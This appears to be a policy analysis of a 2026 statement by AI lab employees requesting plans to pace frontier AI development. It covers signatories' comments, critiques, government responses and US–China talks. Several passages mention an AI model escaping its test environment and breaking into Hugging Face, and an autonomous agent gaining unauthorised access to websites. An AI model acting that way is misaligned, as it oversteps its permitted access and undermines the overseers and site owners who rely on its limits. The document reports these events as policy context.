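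Tim Fist, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that the statement does not specify any intervention and contains no evidence that would convince a lawmaker. He suggested starting with staff and expertise inside government, more transparency from developers and stricter enforcement of controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz agreed but warned against doing only those things, because diplomacy takes time too. He thought it would have been a serious mistake to put any of these suggestions in the statement.

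The 70 comments that signatories posted beside their names suggest why. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, wants any limits to be based on measured risk and to avoid "arbitrary thresholds", a condition that could rule out the simple caps on computation in MIRI's draft treaty. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warns that rules covering only public models would lead labs to keep their most capable models private. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller laboratory, thinks many proposals for a pause would put AI under the control of a few people. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now, while Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI is "deeply wary" of how any government might use the technology. They could all sign a request for tools, but a draft law would probably have divided them.

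### Why it attracted new people

Vie McCoy of OpenAI called the letter the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". McCoy opposes stopping AI development and liked that the signatories asked the government for something laboratories cannot do by themselves.

Other signatories had similar reservations about slowing down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing AI to be extremely difficult and thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a researched plan than an improvised one. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

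But the list also includes people who want much more. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, with no known way to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". She and Hadfield could sign the same text because it concerns only the next step, and each could expect to win the later argument about whether to use the tools.

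It also helped that signing was safe, since both leading companies approved, nobody had to give up any work, and people could sign anonymously. The employees also had a practical reason to involve the government. Two of them, Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, mention antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. Laboratories that agreed privately to slow down might be accused of running a cartel.

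The request is easy to sign, so signatures reveal less about what the signatories would accept. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thinks coordination becomes possible once people in the labs, the United States and China all see that the others want to slow down too. But the statement shows only that many employees want the option to slow down. In the two-developer game, a developer has to be confident that its rival will hold back, and Anthropic's staff cannot infer from 330 signatures at OpenAI that OpenAI will do so.

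### Ball signs

Dean Ball objected in 2025 that nobody could safely implement a ban on superintelligence. By July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed the request. He wrote that he did not know whether or when anybody would need to slow AI down, but that "we need a plan for *how* we will do it", and that failing to make one would be negligent.

The statement contains no prohibition, so Ball could sign it without giving up his objections to bans. He thought an AI takeover very unlikely, but someone who thinks so can still want a plan in case that estimate is wrong. His new employer also endorsed the statement, which made signing easier.

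Ball does seem to have changed his position on one point. In 2025 he had assumed that a ban would have to be global, but he now thought an agreement could begin with the United States and China, along with the countries that would follow their lead. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar structure, although Ball did not endorse MIRI's limits.

Ball signed a request for a plan, although the request did not include one. His signature is some evidence that a critic of vagueness can be persuaded to sign a vague text if it asks for a design instead of a ban.

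### Soares's criticism and Mowshowitz's defence

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause and concluded that it understates the danger. Mowshowitz reproduced the criticism and replied to most of it.

- **A better future is "not guaranteed".** Soares thinks this is a strange way to describe a dispute among experts over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it. Mowshowitz also found this sentence too soft.
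- **Automated research may outrun human control.** Soares calls this "solid" and was glad that so many people agreed on it.
- **"To realize AI's potential".** For Soares, this assumes that AI is basically good and needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz thinks he is right about the direction but too harsh.
- **Society may need to buy time to "address emerging risks".** Soares suspects that readers will think of models that hack other companies, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz replies that the ambiguity is deliberate and correct.
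- **Time for security measures and oversight.** Soares expects both to be useless once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz thinks they help a little, and that people who accept them as necessary can find out later that they are not enough.
- **"Building on work already underway".** Soares reads this as a pretence that the companies have things under control. Mowshowitz reads it as a pitch to the White House, which is more likely to extend an existing policy than to start a new one.

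Soares would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He thought the word "may" made that claim modest enough for anyone. Mowshowitz also preferred this sentence, but believed the statement would have lost many signatures if it had said "stop". For the same reason, he liked the verb "pace", which Soares considered evasive.

Mowshowitz is probably right that stronger wording would have lost signatures, since McCoy and Hadfield had said why they would hesitate over it. How many is unclear, because nobody seems to have shown employees both versions. Even if half had refused, several hundred employees asking for the option to stop might have alarmed a senator more than 1,386 asking for the option to pace. Soares has the better case if the aim was to inform the public about the danger, but the milder wording was a sensible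 choice if the aim was to get the companies and the White House to begin work. In that case, the choice should be judged by whether they did begin.

### What followed

Most of what followed the statement was talk. The table separates legally binding steps from the rest and includes one step that came before the statement.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 July | Anthropic suspends two models to comply with export controls | Yes |
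| 3 September | State legislators ask laboratories to agree on a pacing framework | No |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded outside evaluators | No |
| 26 September | The US and China announce an incident channel and a dialogue | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | No |
| 19 November | New US limits on chip exports take effect | Yes |
| 20 November | US officials report understandings with China on AI | No |

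*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. The legislators had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California. They wanted the laboratories to negotiate the framework together, third parties to verify it, and the framework to last until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. The legislators answered more of the five questions than the employees did, but they specified no threshold or penalty.

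After the employees asked a government to act because companies could not, lawmakers asked the companies to act because government was too slow. The lawmakers were right that laboratories can sign an agreement faster than legislators can write a law. But the employees also had a point, because an agreement without government approval may run into the antitrust problem that Chan and Penington raised, which the lawmakers did not address.

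Nine days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested such evaluators as a way to expose secret racing sooner, so this is the most useful of that autumn's promises for verification. But Anthropic can withdraw it, as it withdrew its promise to pause.

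The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It also covers how each company manages its own risks, not how fast they all develop AI.

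The binding acts relied on powers that officials already had. Nolan reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The November rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. It requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Export controls gave the government something close to a veto over releases and chips, but they did not limit how fast an American laboratory could train its next model. Sanders and Casar had introduced a bill to do that, but Congress had not passed one.

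### The US–China channel

The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI before the employees signed anything. At a summit in May, Trump and Xi Jinping decided to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the main concern was keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

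After their September summit in Washington, the two governments also announced a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled the dialogue for November. But Trump told reporters that day that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open it up. Shulman had argued that a large lead leaves room for caution, but Trump treated it as a reason to keep going.

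Even a modest incident channel would need institutions behind it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff. He thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Mandatory reporting would also help governments coordinate a slowdown, which they cannot do without knowing what their own laboratories are doing. By the next summit, the two sides had only agreed "in principle to explore" notification, and its scope and operation remained unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

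Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, with aims including sharing good practice for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. It is unclear whether the dialogue ever held its own session. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing no longer knew whom in Washington to talk to.

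The summit produced three statements on AI, none with any detail.

- In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
- Bessent said on 20 November that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden about nuclear weapons.
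- Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what they would be or when negotiations would start.

The last of these is a change of tone from a president who had rejected brakes on AI eight weeks earlier. But on the day he met Xi, he also told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and the new chip rule took effect. Four months after the employees made their request, the US government had not publicly begun the effort they asked for.

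### What caused the shift

Alarming incidents, faster progress in capabilities and years of campaigning could each explain why so many insiders and officials began to talk about slowing AI down in 2026.

The evidence that incidents prompted the statement is mostly their timing. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, on 21 July, a week before the statement appeared. Nolan describes widespread alarm inside and outside the laboratories. The state legislators cited such incidents and called them a "warning shot". The US–China agenda may have changed too. In May Bessent stressed non-state actors, and by late September he also mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

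However, Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for almost the same thing before the break-in. Axios reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. The following Monday, Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Both companies gave automated AI research as a reason. The July text also probably took more than a week to negotiate, since several rival companies had to accept it. The break-in can therefore explain the urgency in July, and perhaps the number of signatures, but not why the two companies already held this position in June.

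The signatories' comments also suggest that faster capabilities prompted the request. More than 20 of the 70 comments mention the speed of progress or AI that does AI research. Only one, by Walker Smith of Meta, names the Hugging Face break-in. Several describe changes in the signatories' own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, writes that the models do more of the work every month. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote his own code a year earlier and now gives instructions to Claude. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and still found the recent pace "a shock".

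These comments are useful but not decisive. Only about 6% of the signatories left one, and people commenting on a text about automated research tend to write about it. Incidents and capabilities are also hard to separate, since a weaker model could not have got out of the test environment. David Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, guessed that many people had signed from "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

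None of the 70 comments credits an earlier campaign. McCoy evidently knew of previous letters and had not found them reasonable. Public support for a pause was no higher in 2026 than after the 2023 letter. Beijing agreed to the dialogue in May although PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia. If campaigners helped make the request possible, they did not do it by directly persuading the signatories, or at least the signatories do not remember it that way.

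A campaign may make a subject respectable without anyone mentioning it when they explain why they signed. An engineer who would have feared ridicule for signing in 2022 but not in 2026 might never ask what had changed. But the campaigns may also have made the statement milder, if the organisers chose "pace" because critics had spent three years attacking "pause".

Better evidence is obtainable, and much of it is in the hands of a few organisers and companies.

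- The organisers presumably know when they began drafting and who agreed to sign before 21 July. A long list of early signatures would show that the break-in was not necessary.
- Earlier drafts would show whether anybody removed the word "pause", and correspondence might show why.
- An interviewer could ask signatories whether they would have signed the same text in January, and whether they had refused the letters of 2023 and 2025. People tend to overrate vivid events when they explain themselves, so dated messages would be more reliable than memories.
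- Someone could compare how the share of signatories changed within each company from one letter to the next. Anthropic's higher share in July proves little, because it has long recruited people who worry about safety.

On present evidence, faster progress in capabilities best explains why the companies changed their position in June, and the break-in best explains why state legislators spoke up in September. The evidence that earlier opposition had an influence is the weakest, but that influence is also the one these records are least likely to capture.

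Influence may now also run from the laboratories to the campaigners. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against handing society over to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, without waiting for 2027.
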